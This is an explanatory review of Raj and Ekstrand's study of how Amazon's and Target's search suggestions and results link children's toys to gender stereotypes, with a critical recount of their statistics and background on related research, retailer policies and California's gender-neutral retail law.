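# Amifa Raj and Michael Ekstrand on gender stereotypes in searches for children's products

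## What the study asked and where it fits in Ekstrand's work

Gender stereotypes are shared beliefs and expectations about people based on their gender, such as the idea that trucks are for boys and dolls are for girls. Researchers have long studied how packaging, advertising and store displays spread these stereotypes in children's products. In *Fire Dragon and Unicorn Princess* (2022), Amifa Raj and Michael Ekstrand, then at Boise State University in Idaho, looked for them in the search engines of the American retailers Amazon and Target. They presented the paper at a workshop on electronic commerce in Madrid in July 2022. Their central finding was that both search engines tended to link each toy to the gender that earlier research and campaigns had documented for it.

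Raj and Ekstrand chose Amazon because it is the most widely used shopping site in the United States. They chose Target because the company had publicly moved away from sorting toys by gender, and they wanted to know whether its search engine reflected the change. Their aim was to show that the problem exists and to prompt others to study it. They describe the work as "not primarily an audit study" and say they do not mean to judge particular companies. They searched for toys from existing lists of stereotyped products rather than using shoppers' actual queries, so their method suits that aim better than it would suit a ranking of retailers.

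### Suggestions and results

When a shopper types "cars for" into a retailer's search box, the site usually suggests a few ways to complete the phrase, and one may be "cars for boys". Search engines typically learn these query suggestions from data, so the suggestion reflects an existing link between cars and boys. Raj and Ekstrand are concerned that it may also strengthen that link by nudging a shopper who has not mentioned a child's gender to click on a phrase that specifies one.

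Once the shopper runs the search, the site returns a ranked list, with the products that the engine estimates to be most relevant at the top. Gender can affect the results of both gendered and neutral queries. A gendered query names a gender, and "cars for boys" and "cars for girls" brought up different products, with different colors and different words in their titles. A shopper who types "for girls" has asked for different results, so what matters is how they differ. A neutral query, such as "cars for kids", doesn't name a gender. If its results share more products with the boys' list than with the girls' list, the engine is linking cars to boys without being asked to.

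### Two kinds of harm

Nobody in these examples is denied a product, so any harm needs to be described carefully. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (Ekstrand, Das and colleagues, 2022) provides the terms for doing so. The survey groups search engines, recommender systems and similar tools as "information access systems", which select and order items from a large collection to meet a user's need.

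Distributional harm is the unfair division of something useful. Suppose two writers produce documents that are equally relevant to a search, and the engine regularly puts one near the top and the other far down. Only one item can be first in a list, so one writer loses the exposure that the other gains. Representational harm, an idea that Ekstrand and colleagues take from the researcher Kate Crawford, lies in how a system portrays people or things. Their example is a set of search results that discourages girls from seeing themselves as possible chief executives, even though the girls aren't competing for a place in the list.

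The two can overlap. If a site fails to label a children's book as one, it misdescribes the book and the author loses readers. Ekstrand and colleagues also distinguish representational harm from skew in a system's internal workings. An engine's stored numerical description of a product may carry a stereotype that another part of the system cancels out, so users never see it. Raj and Ekstrand measured only what the two sites showed to a user, which is where a representational harm would have to appear.

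Ekstrand and colleagues say that most of the earlier research they survey on fairness in search and recommendation concerned distribution. One example is Ekstrand's own work with Daniel Kluver on the gender of book authors, *Exploring Author Gender in Book Rating and Recommendation* (2018). Among books whose author's gender was known, women had written 22.7% of those in the Library of Congress catalog and 30.6% of those that users had rated on Amazon. On the reading site Goodreads, they had written 37.7% of the books but received 48.2% of the additions to readers' shelves. The researchers then sampled 1,000 users, generated 50 recommendations for each, and compared women's share of those lists with their share of the users' own reading. All of these figures measure women's share of attention, and none measures how a system portrays women who write.

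A few researchers had already studied portrayal. Matthew Kay and colleagues documented stereotypes in image searches for occupations in 2015. In 2020 Alessandro Fabris and colleagues proposed a measure of how much ranked documents reinforce gender stereotypes, which Raj and Ekstrand regard as the closest work to their own. Fabris and colleagues tested well-known ranking algorithms on a standard research collection, whereas Raj and Ekstrand examined products and query suggestions in live online stores. Ekstrand's survey covers query suggestions only briefly because so few people had studied their fairness.

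### What toys do to children

Raj and Ekstrand write that early play with gender-stereotyped products has a long-term impact on children's skills, personality and career interests. Some of the evidence for this is weaker than they imply.

The best-supported claim is that different toys exercise different abilities. *Not All Math Activities Are Equal in Terms of Gender Stereotypes* cites findings that children who played more often with puzzles and blocks had greater spatial ability, and that a total of one hour with a number board game improved preschoolers' grasp of numbers. *Peer Toy Play as a Gateway to Children's Gender Flexibility* (Spinner, Cameron and Calogero, 2018) cites research linking cars and video games to visuospatial skills, and dolls to nurturing and empathy. If boys mostly get cars and video games and girls mostly get dolls, they practice different skills.

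It is harder to establish whether this carries through to adult life. Kung (2021), in *Preschool Gender-Typed Play Behavior Predicts Adolescent Gender-Typed Occupational Interests*, followed 400 children in the southwest of England whose parents had described their play at age three and a half. Kung compared children whose play was markedly more masculine than the norm for their gender with those whose play was markedly more feminine, and with a randomly chosen control group. At 13, the masculine players, girls as well as boys, were more interested in jobs such as scientist or ship captain. The difference was small to medium, at 0.27 standard deviations from the control group and 0.47 from the feminine players. Early play accounted for about 4% of the variation in those interests, compared with 46% for the child's gender. Kung adjusted for the mother's education and occupation and for how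 well the children thought they did at school. But the children were not assigned toys to play with, so a three-year-old's fondness for trucks may be an early sign of the leanings that later draw the child to engineering, rather than a cause of them.

Experiments can avoid that problem, though the one by Spinner and colleagues covered a much shorter period. They randomly assigned 82 British children aged four to seven to see a magazine picture of a girl with a toy pony and a boy with a toy car, or the same picture with the toys swapped. Children who saw the swapped version became more open-minded about who may play with what, and about whom they themselves would play with, but their own toy preferences did not differ from those of the other group.

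Ebert, Jost and Jansen (2025), in *No relationship between gender stereotypes and mental rotation in preschool girls*, expected girls who associated spatial toys with boys to do worse at turning shapes in their heads. Among 52 girls, they found no link between this association and speed, and the girls with the stronger association were, if anything, more accurate. Providing the right toy also doesn't ensure that parents use it equally with sons and daughters. *Developing a novel measure of non-rigid, ductile spatial skill* cites an experiment in which parents received an engineering toy packaged with a storybook. They spent more time on the toy with sons and more time on the book with daughters. There is decent reason, then, to care which toys children get and how adults present them, but none of these studies tested whether a stereotyped page of search results changes a child.

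### Campaigns, retailers and California's law

Although the science was not settled, two British campaigns, Let Toys Be Toys and the Fawcett Society's Smash Stereotypes, pressed companies to stop marketing toys by gender. Raj and Ekstrand used the Fawcett Society's list of stereotyped toys as one of their sources.

In *What's in Store* (August 2015), Target promised to remove references to gender from its toy aisles, along with the pink, blue, yellow and green paper behind the shelves, and to label children's bedding simply for kids. It kept gendered signs for clothing, where sizes and fit differ. The changes applied to physical stores, and the announcement did not cover the search engine on Target's website.

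LEGO followed in October 2021, pledging in its *Girls are ready to overcome gender norms* to work with the Geena Davis Institute on Gender in Media and UNICEF to rid its products and marketing of gender bias. The company had commissioned an online survey of 6,844 parents and children in seven countries. When asked directly, 59% of parents said they encouraged sons to build with LEGO bricks, and 48% said they encouraged daughters to. The gap was far wider on a test of implicit bias, at 76% to 24%. Raj and Ekstrand credit LEGO with deciding to end gender-based categories, but the company had done this before the pledge. According to WHYY's *Lego says it will work to rid its toys of harmful gender bias*, a spokesperson said that customers had been unable to search LEGO's products by gender for years, and would not say whether any particular toy would change.

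California went further and passed a law, though a much milder one than its sponsors first proposed. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1084* (2021), as introduced that February, would have made large department stores display most of their toys, childcare items and children's clothing in undivided areas without "boys" or "girls" signs. It would also have required their websites to have a kids', unisex or gender-neutral section. The final law dropped both the website requirement and clothing. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on October 9, 2021, and the University of San Diego's *AB-1084* guide calls California the first state with a law of this kind.

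The remaining provision requires department stores with at least 500 employees in California to maintain a gender-neutral area with a "reasonable selection" of toys and childcare items. They may keep their boys' and girls' sections too. Since January 2024, stores that don't comply risk a penalty of up to $250 for a first violation and up to $500 for later ones. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *Gender neutral retail departments* (2021), describes these penalties as "vanishingly small" next to the stores' revenues and reports that the retail industry had dropped its opposition. Supporters argued that a neutral section would spare children the message that a toy is not for them. The California Family Council, which opposed the measure, replied that stores should decide how to sell their goods from market research. FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* still listed the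 law with the same terms as of January 1, 2026.

A retail chain could therefore remove the pink backing from its shelves and set up a gender-neutral aisle in California while its search engine still suggested "for girls" to anyone who typed the name of a doll.

### From a position paper to Drexel

Raj and Ekstrand raised concerns about gender stereotypes in search a year before they measured them. In *Pink for Princesses, Blue for Superheroes*, Raj, Milton and Ekstrand (2021) considered classrooms, where teachers look for materials and children look things up. They searched Amazon for "pencil boxes for kids" and got plain, rather dull boxes. The site's suggestions for "pencil boxes" included versions for girls and for boys. The girls' version led to shiny pink boxes with unicorns and rainbows, and the boys' version to blue and green ones with superheroes, sea creatures and video game prints.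 They worried that a child who wants an appealing pencil box has to pick a gendered one, even though a neutral option exists.

They also searched for "ballet" and "pirate" on Google and on Kiddle, a search engine for children. On Google, all but one of the people pictured for "ballet" appeared to be female, in soft colors with a lot of pink. The results for "pirate" showed only male characters, mostly in black and red. Kiddle's results were similar. These examples are weaker than the pencil boxes because part of the imbalance may reflect who dances ballet and who appears in pirate stories, and it is not obvious what a search engine should do about that. Ekstrand and colleagues face the same difficulty with pictures of chief executives, and they leave open whether results should show who holds the job now or who could hold it.

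A handful of chosen searches cannot show how common the pattern is, and Raj and colleagues offered theirs as motivation for a research agenda in four parts:

- **Measurement:** how stereotypes appear in lists of results, and what data and metrics could detect them.
- **Cause:** how much comes from product descriptions, from users' behavior, or from the language models inside the systems.
- **Impact:** whether exposure through search changes children's behavior, and how to separate its influence from that of family and the rest of society.
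- **Mitigation:** what changes to data, algorithms or design would help, and what teachers want from these tools.

*Fire Dragon and Unicorn Princess* takes up measurement and leaves the other three for later work.

Ekstrand published on both kinds of harm around the time of the toy study. The survey of fairness research came out in the same month, July 2022, as did his and Raj's comparison of metrics for fairness in ranked results, which concerns distributional harm. In March 2023 he and Raj, with Christine Pinney and Alex Hanna, published a review of how research on information access uses gender. Ekstrand joined Drexel University that year, according to its *Michael Ekstrand* page, and works there on making search and recommendation serve a just and well-informed society. He leads a laboratory on the social effects of information access and, according to TU Wien's *Michael Ekstrand* page,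 helps direct POPROX, which is building shared infrastructure for studying recommender systems with real users.

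## How often query suggestions added a gender to a toy

To test the two search engines, Raj and Ekstrand needed toys that other people had already linked to a gender, so that they wouldn't be deciding for themselves what counts as a stereotype. They merged lists from four sources, removed duplicates, and sorted the toys into boys', girls' and neutral groups.

### Where the toy list came from

The four sources covered different subjects. Richardson and Simpson (1982), in *Children, Gender, and Social Structure*, analyzed what children asked for in letters to Santa Claus. Blakemore and Centers (2005) had 292 undergraduates rate 126 toys as suitable for boys, girls or both. Murnen, Greenfield and colleagues (2016), in *Boys Act and Girls Appear*, examined how 180 Halloween costumes, 150 dolls and action figures, and 113 characters on valentine cards portrayed each gender. Culhane and Bazeley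 (2019), in *Gender stereotyping in early childhood*, reviewed research for the Fawcett Society, the charity behind the Smash Stereotypes campaign, on how each generation of children picks up gender norms.

A documented label can therefore mean that children of one gender asked for a toy, that students thought it suited that gender, that it depicts a character of that gender, or that campaigners objected to it. These meanings can conflict. The list puts "power ranger valentine" under girls, apparently because a single card in the 2016 study showed a female Power Ranger. Most characters on the Power Rangers cards were male, and the researchers found that the female Ranger was among the least stereotypically feminine female characters in their study. If a site completed the phrase with "for boys", Raj and Ekstrand's method would count that as a departure from the stereotype.

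Merging the sources also removed information about how strongly each toy was associated with a gender. Blakemore and Centers had sorted toys into five groups, from strongly masculine to strongly feminine, but the merged list has only three.

| Documented label | Entries | Typical | Odd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boys | 66 | dinosaur toys, train set, nerf guns | depots, grill, educational material |
| Girls | 61 | dollhouses, tea set, tiara | broom, power ranger valentine, doctors kit |
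| Neutral | 31 | crayons, puzzles, scooter | live animals, bus, doctor kit |

The printed list has 158 entries, and two of them, "construction toys" and "pink ice skates", appear twice. It classes "doctors kit" as a girls' toy but "doctor kit" as neutral. "Depots" and "doll-humanoid" look more like a researcher's categories than searches a parent would type. Adults buy grills, brooms and sewing machines for themselves, so the suggestions for those words may be unrelated to children. Flaws like these mostly add noise, which makes it harder to find a match between the sites and the list.

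### From suggestions to a label

Raj and Ekstrand used a program to send a query for each toy to Amazon and Target and record the suggested completions. In their paper, they describe the query as the toy's name, but in their talk slides they give it as the name followed by "for", as in "truck set for". Adding "for" makes completions that name a recipient more likely, so a shopper who typed only "truck set" would probably see fewer suggestions that mention boys or girls.

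Raj and Ekstrand collected 334 sets of suggestions. Searching for the 158 printed entries on two sites would give 316, and they do not explain the other 18. They may have searched for a few toys that they left out of the printed list. For example, their search results include "toy helicopter" and "remote controlled helicopter", while the list has only "helicopter".

For each toy on each site, they then took three steps:

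1. They counted how often "boy" or "boys" appeared in the suggestions, which gave the boys' score.
2. They counted "girl" or "girls" in the same way, which gave the girls' score.
3. They compared the two scores and labeled the toy with the gender that had the higher one.

In the example on their slides, a toy with a boys' score of 5 and a girls' score of 0 gets the label "for boys".

The rule is easy to follow and repeat, but it ignores the margin, so a toy that scores 3 to 2 gets the same label as one that scores 5 to 0. Counting words can also mislead, because a suggestion such as "clothes for american girl doll" would raise the girls' score even though American Girl is a brand of doll.

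Amazon's search suggestions added a gender to more toys than Target's did. The two sites offered suggestions for a similar share of the toys, so the difference is not due to Target offering suggestions for fewer of them. The paper shows the number of toys only in a bar chart, and its text indicates which site had more but gives no percentage for either.

### Comparing the sites' labels with the documented ones

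A site could add genders to toys without reproducing a stereotype, for example by suggesting "for girls" as often after trucks as after dolls. To check which toys got which gender, Raj and Ekstrand used Jaccard similarity, the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items across both. It ranges from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets.

For each site, Raj and Ekstrand compared the toys its suggestions linked to a gender with the toys documented for that gender. Suppose the documented girls' toys are a doll, a tiara, a tea set, beads, a unicorn and a broom, and a site's suggestions link the doll, the tiara, the tea set and a scooter to girls. The two sets share three of their seven distinct toys, so the similarity is 3/7, or about 0.43.

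A site can have a low similarity score because its labels differ from the documented ones or because it leaves many toys without a gender. If the site in the example had linked only the doll to girls, its one label would have matched, but its similarity would have fallen to 1/6, or about 0.17.

A similarity score is also hard to interpret without knowing what score chance would produce. Standard statistical tests usually assume that the items are a random sample from a larger population. Raj and Ekstrand point out that their toys are not a random or representative sample of anything, and they used randomization tests instead. These tests cover only the toys in the study and estimate how likely a match this close would be if a site's labels had nothing to do with what the toys are.

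For the first test, Raj and Ekstrand kept the documented labels fixed and shuffled the site's own labels among the toys, so the doll's label might end up on the hockey stick. They recalculated the similarity after each shuffle to find the scores that chance alone would produce. The test was one-tailed, so it counted only shuffles that matched the documented labels at least as well as the site's unshuffled labels did. For both Amazon and Target, the resulting probability was below one in 100,000.

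The second test compared the two sites. The researchers randomly swapped labels between Amazon and Target, recalculated both similarity scores, and took the difference. The real difference was larger than chance would explain. If labels did not depend on the site, a difference at least that large in either direction would have a probability below 0.001 (two-tailed test).

The second result is harder to interpret than the first because Amazon attached a gender to more toys, and Jaccard similarity depends on how many toys a site labels. The sites could differ on this measure even if their labels matched the stereotypes equally often. Dividing each site's number of matching labels by the number of toys it labeled would have separated how closely it followed the stereotypes from how often it mentioned a gender.

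### How much the match shows

The first test gives good evidence that the suggestions followed the documented stereotypes to some degree, including at Target, which had removed gendered signs from its toy aisles. It does not show how close the match was. In an invented example, a site links 40 of the 158 entries to girls. By chance, about 15 of those 40 would be among the 61 documented girls' toys. If 28 were, the probability of getting at least that many by chance would be below one in 100,000. Yet 12 of the site's 40 labels would not match, and 33 documented girls' toys would have no girls' label, so the similarity would be about 0.38.

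The very low probability also overstates the evidence somewhat, because the test treats every entry as separate. Of the 61 girls' entries, 14 contain the word "doll", from "barbie doll" to "baby doll stroller", and "fashion doll" appears in both singular and plural. A search engine that associated only dolls with girls could produce 14 matches from that one association. Shuffling scatters the dolls across the list, which makes that many matches look far less likely than they are. The match might well survive a stricter test that kept related toys together when shuffling, but probably with a less extreme figure.

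Ten of the entries are costumes. Children's clothes often come in boys' and girls' sizes, so a suggestion such as "ninja costume for boys" may partly reflect shoppers looking for the right size. Sizing does not explain gendered suggestions for toy robots or tea sets.

The choice of toys limits the findings further. The oldest source appeared 40 years before the study, and the list leaves out any toy that none of the four sources mentioned. The sources were also meant to identify differences between boys and girls, and 127 of the 158 entries have a gendered label. Amazon could have attached a gender to these toys much more often than it does to toys in general.

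The toy names are also not a sample of what people type. Raj and Ekstrand used them because retailers seldom publish records of real searches, particularly when children may be the ones searching. As a result, "depots" counts as much as "nerf guns", though very few people are likely to shop for depots. The study can show that a search engine links certain toys to a gender, but not how often a parent or child would see such a suggestion. Raj and Ekstrand acknowledge both limits, and propose using surveys to build a broader list of toys and collecting queries written by children.

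### The objection to counting only two genders

The scoring covers only boys and girls. This is common in their field, according to *Much Ado About Gender* (Pinney, Raj and colleagues, 2023), a later review that Ekstrand also co-wrote. The reviewers searched four conferences and a journal for papers from 2017 to 2021 that used gender-related words. They found 801 and coded 598 after excluding 203 workshop summaries. Only 73 used gender as a variable, and 62 of those treated it as having two values without acknowledging any others. The other 11 added a category such as "unisex" or acknowledged the limitation, but none affirmed non-binary identities.

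In their review, Pinney and colleagues note that Ekstrand's own research with Kluver on book authors acknowledged non-binary people but used a statistical method that could not include them. The toy study is open to a similar criticism despite its neutral group because, as they point out, a "unisex" category describes the absence of gender, not a non-binary identity.

One possible reply is that the toy study measures the categories retailers use, not anyone's identity. Of the 73 papers, 52 mainly attached gender to users, and some of those guessed it from names, photographs or behavior, which can get a person's gender wrong. Raj and Ekstrand attached gender to toys, using words that the sites displayed. A study has to use the categories "boys" and "girls" to detect whether a search engine divides toys between them. Pinney and colleagues regard audits of a system's behavior as a relatively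 positive use of gender, though they warn that work confined to two genders can reinforce discrimination against people who don't fit either.

The reply justifies counting "boy" and "girl", but not ignoring everything else. A toy with four suggestions ending in "for kids" and one ending in "for girls" gets the same label as a toy with five ending in "for girls". The gendered suggestions also leave out children who are neither boys nor girls, and the scores cannot reflect this. Counting "kids", "children" and "toddlers" as well would have shown how often the sites suggested ways to narrow a search without choosing a gender. This would have been a small change, because each toy could take the label of its most frequent category and Jaccard similarity works with any number of categories. It would also have followed the review's advice to avoid methods that work only for two genders, even when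 the available data has only two.

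## How search results changed with the child's gender

Raj and Ekstrand also studied search results, which shoppers see even if they ignore the search suggestions. For each toy on their list, they ran three searches on Amazon and Target, such as "action figures for boys", "action figures for girls" and the neutral "action figures for kids", and saved the product titles. They also ran broad gendered searches such as "toys for boys" and "books for girls". They then compared the words in the boys' and girls' titles, and checked whether the neutral results were more like the boys' or the girls'.

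### Words that appeared for only one gender

For the word comparison, Raj and Ekstrand used standard language-processing software to drop filler words such as "the", reduce words to their basic form, and keep only nouns and adjectives. They counted the remaining words and discarded any that appeared for both genders. The table lists some of the most frequent words left for each search.

| Search | Boys only, Amazon | Boys only, Target | Girls only, Amazon | Girls only, Target |
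|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toys | truck, car, dinosaur, construction | blaster, truck, nerf, dart | princess, makeup, doll, unicorn | baby, fashion, puppy, hair |
| Games | blaster, gun, dart, magnetic | connect, blue, sparkle, baby | dance, rainbow, crafts, candy | princess, minnie, perfection, upwords |
| Sports | boxing, gloves, tee, rocket | football, bat, ball, archery | bra, yoga, crop, tennis | bra, purple, slip, strappy |
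| Books | awesome, goodnight, tree, knight | captain, underpants, battle, booger | unicorn, confident, beautiful, mystery | power, brave, frozen, stories |
| Learning material | card, classroom, leapfrog, frustration | leapfrog, vtech, bilingual, words | homeschool, tactile, auditory, fishing | princess, beads, crinkle, island |
| All listed toys | dinosaur, fire, blue, car | war, black, blue, action | princess, pink, unicorn, purple | princess, mermaid, pink, fashion |

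The toy searches followed the stereotypes closely on both sites, and so did the pooled results for all the listed toys. The contrast was most striking in the sports searches, where "sports for boys" brought up sports equipment and "sports for girls" brought up mostly clothes. Raj and Ekstrand connect this to the earlier finding by Murnen and colleagues that boys' products emphasize action and girls' products emphasize appearance. Part of the contrast may come from literal word matching, since "sports bra" contains the word "sports", but equipment would still have been harder to find with the girls' search.

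Other words fit no stereotype. "Sparkle" and "baby" appeared only for boys' games on Target, and "tennis" and "gym" only for girls' sports on Amazon. Amazon's words for learning materials showed no obvious pattern. Amazon's words for girls' books included "confident" and "mystery", and Target's included "power" and "brave".

Target's results for boys' books show the risk of reading too much into these lists. Raj and Ekstrand describe the words for boys' books as adventurous, but eight of Target's ten words occur in a single title, *Captain Underpants and the Big, Bad Battle of the Bionic Booger Boy*, and a ninth, "hardy", probably comes from the Hardy Boys detective series. Both names contain "boy", so the search engine may simply have matched the word in the query.

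Discarding shared words also exaggerates the contrast. If "ball" appeared in 30 boys' titles and one girls' title, it would drop out of the comparison, while a word found in three boys' titles and no girls' titles would stay. The published lists don't include counts. Any two lists of products would have some words unique to each, though chance alone would be unlikely to put trucks in one and princesses in the other. Raj and Ekstrand treat this part as qualitative evidence, which seems right.

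### Which gender the neutral results resembled

The neutral searches are a stricter test because the shopper has not mentioned a gender. For each toy, Raj and Ekstrand calculated the Jaccard similarity (shared products divided by all distinct products) between the neutral list and each gendered list. They called the toy boy-aligned or girl-aligned according to which similarity was higher.

On Amazon, the results of the neutral search for a dollhouse had a similarity of 0.09 to the boys' results and 0.20 to the girls' results. If each search returned 24 products, the neutral and boys' lists would share four of their 44 distinct products (4/44, or 0.09), and the neutral and girls' lists would share eight of their 40 (8/40, or 0.20).

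The figure of 24 is illustrative, because the paper does not report how many products each search returned. The real lists were probably longer. The neutral search for jewelry scored 0.01 against the boys' search, but even one shared product between lists of 24 would give 1/47, or 0.02. *Auditing the Grid-Based Placement of Private Label Products on E-commerce Search Result Pages* (2024) reports 60 results per page on Amazon's Indian site. With 60 products per list, the dollhouse scores would correspond to 10 and 20 shared products.

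With either length, at least half of the neutral dollhouse results appeared in neither gendered list. "Girl-aligned" therefore means that the neutral results were closer to the girls' results than to the boys', not that most of them were products for girls.

Many of the toys with the widest gaps fit common gender stereotypes. Amazon's most boy-aligned item was military toys, at 0.21 for boys and 0.04 for girls, and its most girl-aligned was a vanity set, at 0.08 for boys and 0.24 for girls. On Target, toy drones scored 0.33 for boys and 0 for girls, and fashion dolls scored 0 for boys and 0.50 for girls. Unexpectedly, Target's neutral results for baking kits and cupcake makers leaned toward boys, and those for toy helicopters leaned strongly toward girls, at 0.02 for boys and 0.41 for girls.

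### Recounting the matches

Raj and Ekstrand report that 97% of the top gender-aligned items on Amazon and 72% of those on Target matched their documented labels. They list the 20 most boy-aligned and 20 most girl-aligned items on each site with their documented labels, so readers can check the percentages.

The published match rates for Amazon and Target seem to have been calculated differently. With the labels as printed, 38 of Amazon's 40 items match (95%). Getting the published 97% requires leaving out the one item labeled neutral, a drum set. On Target, 29 of 40 items match (72.5%), which agrees with the published figure. Leaving out Target's three neutral items too would raise its rate to 78%.

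Some of the printed labels also contradict the study's own toy list. The castle tent and the Sully costume (a monster from the film *Monsters, Inc.*) are boys' items on the toy list but girls' items in the results. The wagon is neutral on the toy list but a boys' item in the results. Toy animals are neutral on the toy list but a boys' item in the results for Amazon and a girls' item in those for Target. In all these cases, the printed label agrees with the site's alignment, so each error adds a match. Using the toy list's labels lowers the number of matches to about 35 for Amazon and 26 for Target.

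| Way of counting | Amazon | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Published figure | 97% | 72% |
| Printed labels, all items | 38 of 40 (95%) | 29 of 40 (72.5%) |
| Printed labels, neutral items left out | 38 of 39 (97%) | 29 of 37 (78%) |
| Toy list's labels, all items | 35 of 40 (88%) | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Expected by chance, all items | about 16 of 40 (40%) | about 16 of 40 (40%) |

Boys' and girls' labels each cover about 40% of the toy list, so about 40% of results would match by chance if a site's alignment had nothing to do with the toy. Both sites are well above that even on the strictest count. If the toys were independent, chance would produce 26 or more matches out of 40 only about once in a thousand tries. The true probability is higher because similar toys tend to give similar results, but the recount only weakens the published result and does not overturn it.

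One of Target's mismatches is also doubtful. Its most boy-aligned item was the Power Ranger valentine, which had a questionable girls' label, and most people would probably call that result stereotypical.

### Why single toys are unreliable

Raj and Ekstrand write that the results reflected the documented stereotypes "to a significant extent", but they report no significance test for this part of the study. They could have run one by shuffling the labels, as they did for the query suggestions. Their percentages also cover only the toys with the widest gaps, so the results may well match the stereotypes less closely across the whole list.

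Even among these toys, many gaps are narrow. For 26 of Amazon's 40 items, the boys' and girls' scores differ by less than 0.10. For example, the neutral search for a tea set scored 0.15 against the boys' list and 0.22 against the girls' list. With 60 products per list, the neutral list would share about 16 products with the boys' list and 22 with the girls' list.

Six products may not be much, because search results change even when the query does not. Retailers run out of stock, test different versions of a page, and use data centers that sometimes return different results. Hannak, Soeller and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites*, explain how to account for this variation. To find out whether a site treats users of two browsers differently, a researcher sends the same search once from Safari and twice from Firefox, all at the same moment.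 Any difference between the two Firefox searches is background variation. The browser matters only if Safari's results differ from Firefox's by more than that. When they ran identical searches on the travel site Orbitz, the results had an average similarity of about 0.85 instead of 1.

Raj and Ekstrand do not report repeating a search as a control. If they had searched for "dollhouse for kids" twice, they would have known how much the results of two identical searches differ, and whether both sets leaned toward the girls' results.

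The best available evidence on how much Amazon's results vary when a search is repeated comes from a different country and different products. In *Alexa, in you, I trust!*, Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022) repeated 100 popular searches on Amazon's Indian site, collecting 14 rounds of results. For 88% of the searches, at least seven of the top ten products stayed the same from one round to the next. They considered this stable, which was reasonable for their purpose. But if up to three products in ten can change between rounds, a gap of six in 60 could shrink or reverse.

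Small changes in wording can also change search results. In *Towards Robustness Analysis of E-Commerce Ranking System*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), most of them Amazon researchers, found that "purple dress for women" and "women purple dress" returned entirely different top three products at a leading online retailer. A low similarity between the results for "dolls for kids" and "dolls for boys" is therefore weak evidence that the engine is responding to gender. Comparing "dolls for kids" with "dolls for children" would have shown how much of the difference comes from changing a word.

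The order of the searches could also have affected the results. Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, searched Google for "hawaii" and then for the clothing chain Urban Outfitters, and got results about the chain's stores in Hawaii. The effect disappeared after about ten minutes, and they did not find it on Bing. If a retailer's search engine behaves like Google's did, a neutral search made just after a "for boys" search might return more products for boys. The toy study does not report the order or timing of its searches.

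Ads may also make the lists differ even where the engine's own ranking does not, for example if a toy company pays to appear in searches "for girls". In *Sponsored is the New Organic* (2024), Dash, Ghosh and colleagues report about one ad for every three unpaid results across 1,000 searches on Amazon's American site. Raj and Ekstrand don't say whether they separated ads from unpaid results.

Target's scores may also be based on very short lists of results. In 21 of its 40 rows, one of the two scores is zero, and values such as 0.33 and 0.50 keep recurring. If "power ranger valentine for kids" returned two products and the boys' search returned only one of them, the similarity would be 1/2, and a single product would have created Target's widest boy-aligned gap.

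The paper also appears to contain a few misprints. For example, Target's scores for beads are 0.20 and 0.31, but the difference is printed as 0.28 instead of 0.11. If the scores are correct, beads do not belong among Target's 20 most girl-aligned items.

For nine of the 11 toys on both sites' lists, the neutral results leaned toward the same gender on Amazon and Target. Dinosaur toys and ninja costumes leaned toward boys, for example, and vanity sets and tea party sets toward girls. The other two, toy animals and the WWE action figure (a toy wrestler), leaned in opposite directions on the two sites. Results for the WWE figure leaned toward boys on Amazon, at 0.18 against 0.08, and toward girls on Target, at 0.04 against 0.26. The stores may present wrestling toys differently, or one of the results may be a fluke, and there is no way to tell without repeating the searches.

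That agreement is one reason to think the overall pattern is real. The other is that random variation should not systematically push military toys toward boys and makeup toward girls. It should pull the match toward 40%, so it could hide a stereotype more easily than create one. The evidence that Amazon's results tended to follow the stereotypes is fairly strong, but it is weak for any particular toy.

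More recent work gives further reason to repeat searches. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) compared results collected about two months apart and found a similarity of only 0.45 for ordinary web search and 0.18 for the sources behind Google's AI-written summaries. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search tool, recommends repeating every query and including the variation between runs in the reported uncertainty. Anyone repeating the toy study with an AI shopping assistant would need to do the same.

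Raj and Ekstrand call their study early and exploratory, and say their measures need to be refined and validated. They analyzed only product titles and suggest adding images and descriptions, which would matter for toys whose color or packaging signals a gender that isn't in the title. They covered only two sites and did not study product recommendations, and they note that other sites may show stereotypes differently or not at all.

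### What the results show about Target

Raj and Ekstrand conclude that a retailer can remove gender categories from its stores and website layout, as Target did, while its search engine still has a "latent categorization". Their evidence suggests this can happen. On Target, the neutral searches for toy drones, monster trucks and soldier toys returned some of the same products as the boys' searches but none from the girls' searches. A parent who searched for these toys "for kids" would have seen a selection that leaned toward boys.

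Raj and Ekstrand had no results from before Target changed its policy, so their study does not show whether the change affected its search engine. It also does not show that the engine itself sorts toys by gender, because an engine that only matched words could produce similar lists if manufacturers put "boys" or "girls" in their product titles.

Target's lower match in the recount, 65% against Amazon's 88%, may not be due to the policy. Target's lists may have been short and its scores erratic, which would lower the match even if its search engine were just as stereotyped as Amazon's. Raj and Ekstrand conclude that the two sites showed a similar tendency. The baking kits that leaned toward boys and the helicopters that leaned toward girls could be signs of a less stereotyped store or chance results of a single search. Running the same searches every week for a month or two would help show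 which.

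## Where the stereotypes come from and whether they affect people

Repeating the searches would show more reliably what Amazon and Target return, but not why they return it or how it affects the people who see it. Raj and colleagues put both questions on their research agenda in 2021, and Raj and Ekstrand left them open a year later. Other studies have since partly answered them, mostly in related subjects such as web search, films and image results.

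### What sellers write

A search engine can only return products that sellers have listed, and it relies heavily on the sellers' descriptions. In *Gender Representation Across Online Retail Products*, Pessach and Poblete (2024) analyzed those descriptions on Amazon. Both worked for the company, Poblete while also holding a post at the University of Chile, and they used its internal catalog. Their sample from June 2022 contained about 8.9 million adult and children's products with either a gender word or an inclusive term such as "kids" or "unisex" in the title.

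Among the children's products, 45% named only girls, 19% named only boys, and 36% were inclusive. Pessach and Poblete left out products that mention no gender, which they say are the vast majority, so these are not shares of everything Amazon sells for children. Boys-only titles were especially common for toy vehicles and toy guns, and girls-only titles for doll clothing and craft kits. Puzzles, board games and swings were more often inclusive.

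The words that distinguish the two groups closely resemble those in the toy study. Raj and Ekstrand gave ten words for each gender across all the listed toys on Amazon, and six of each ten are also among the catalog's most distinctive words for that gender: "dinosaur", "blue", "car", "construction", "vehicle" and "truck" for boys, and "princess", "pink", "unicorn", "purple", "doll" and "rainbow" for girls.

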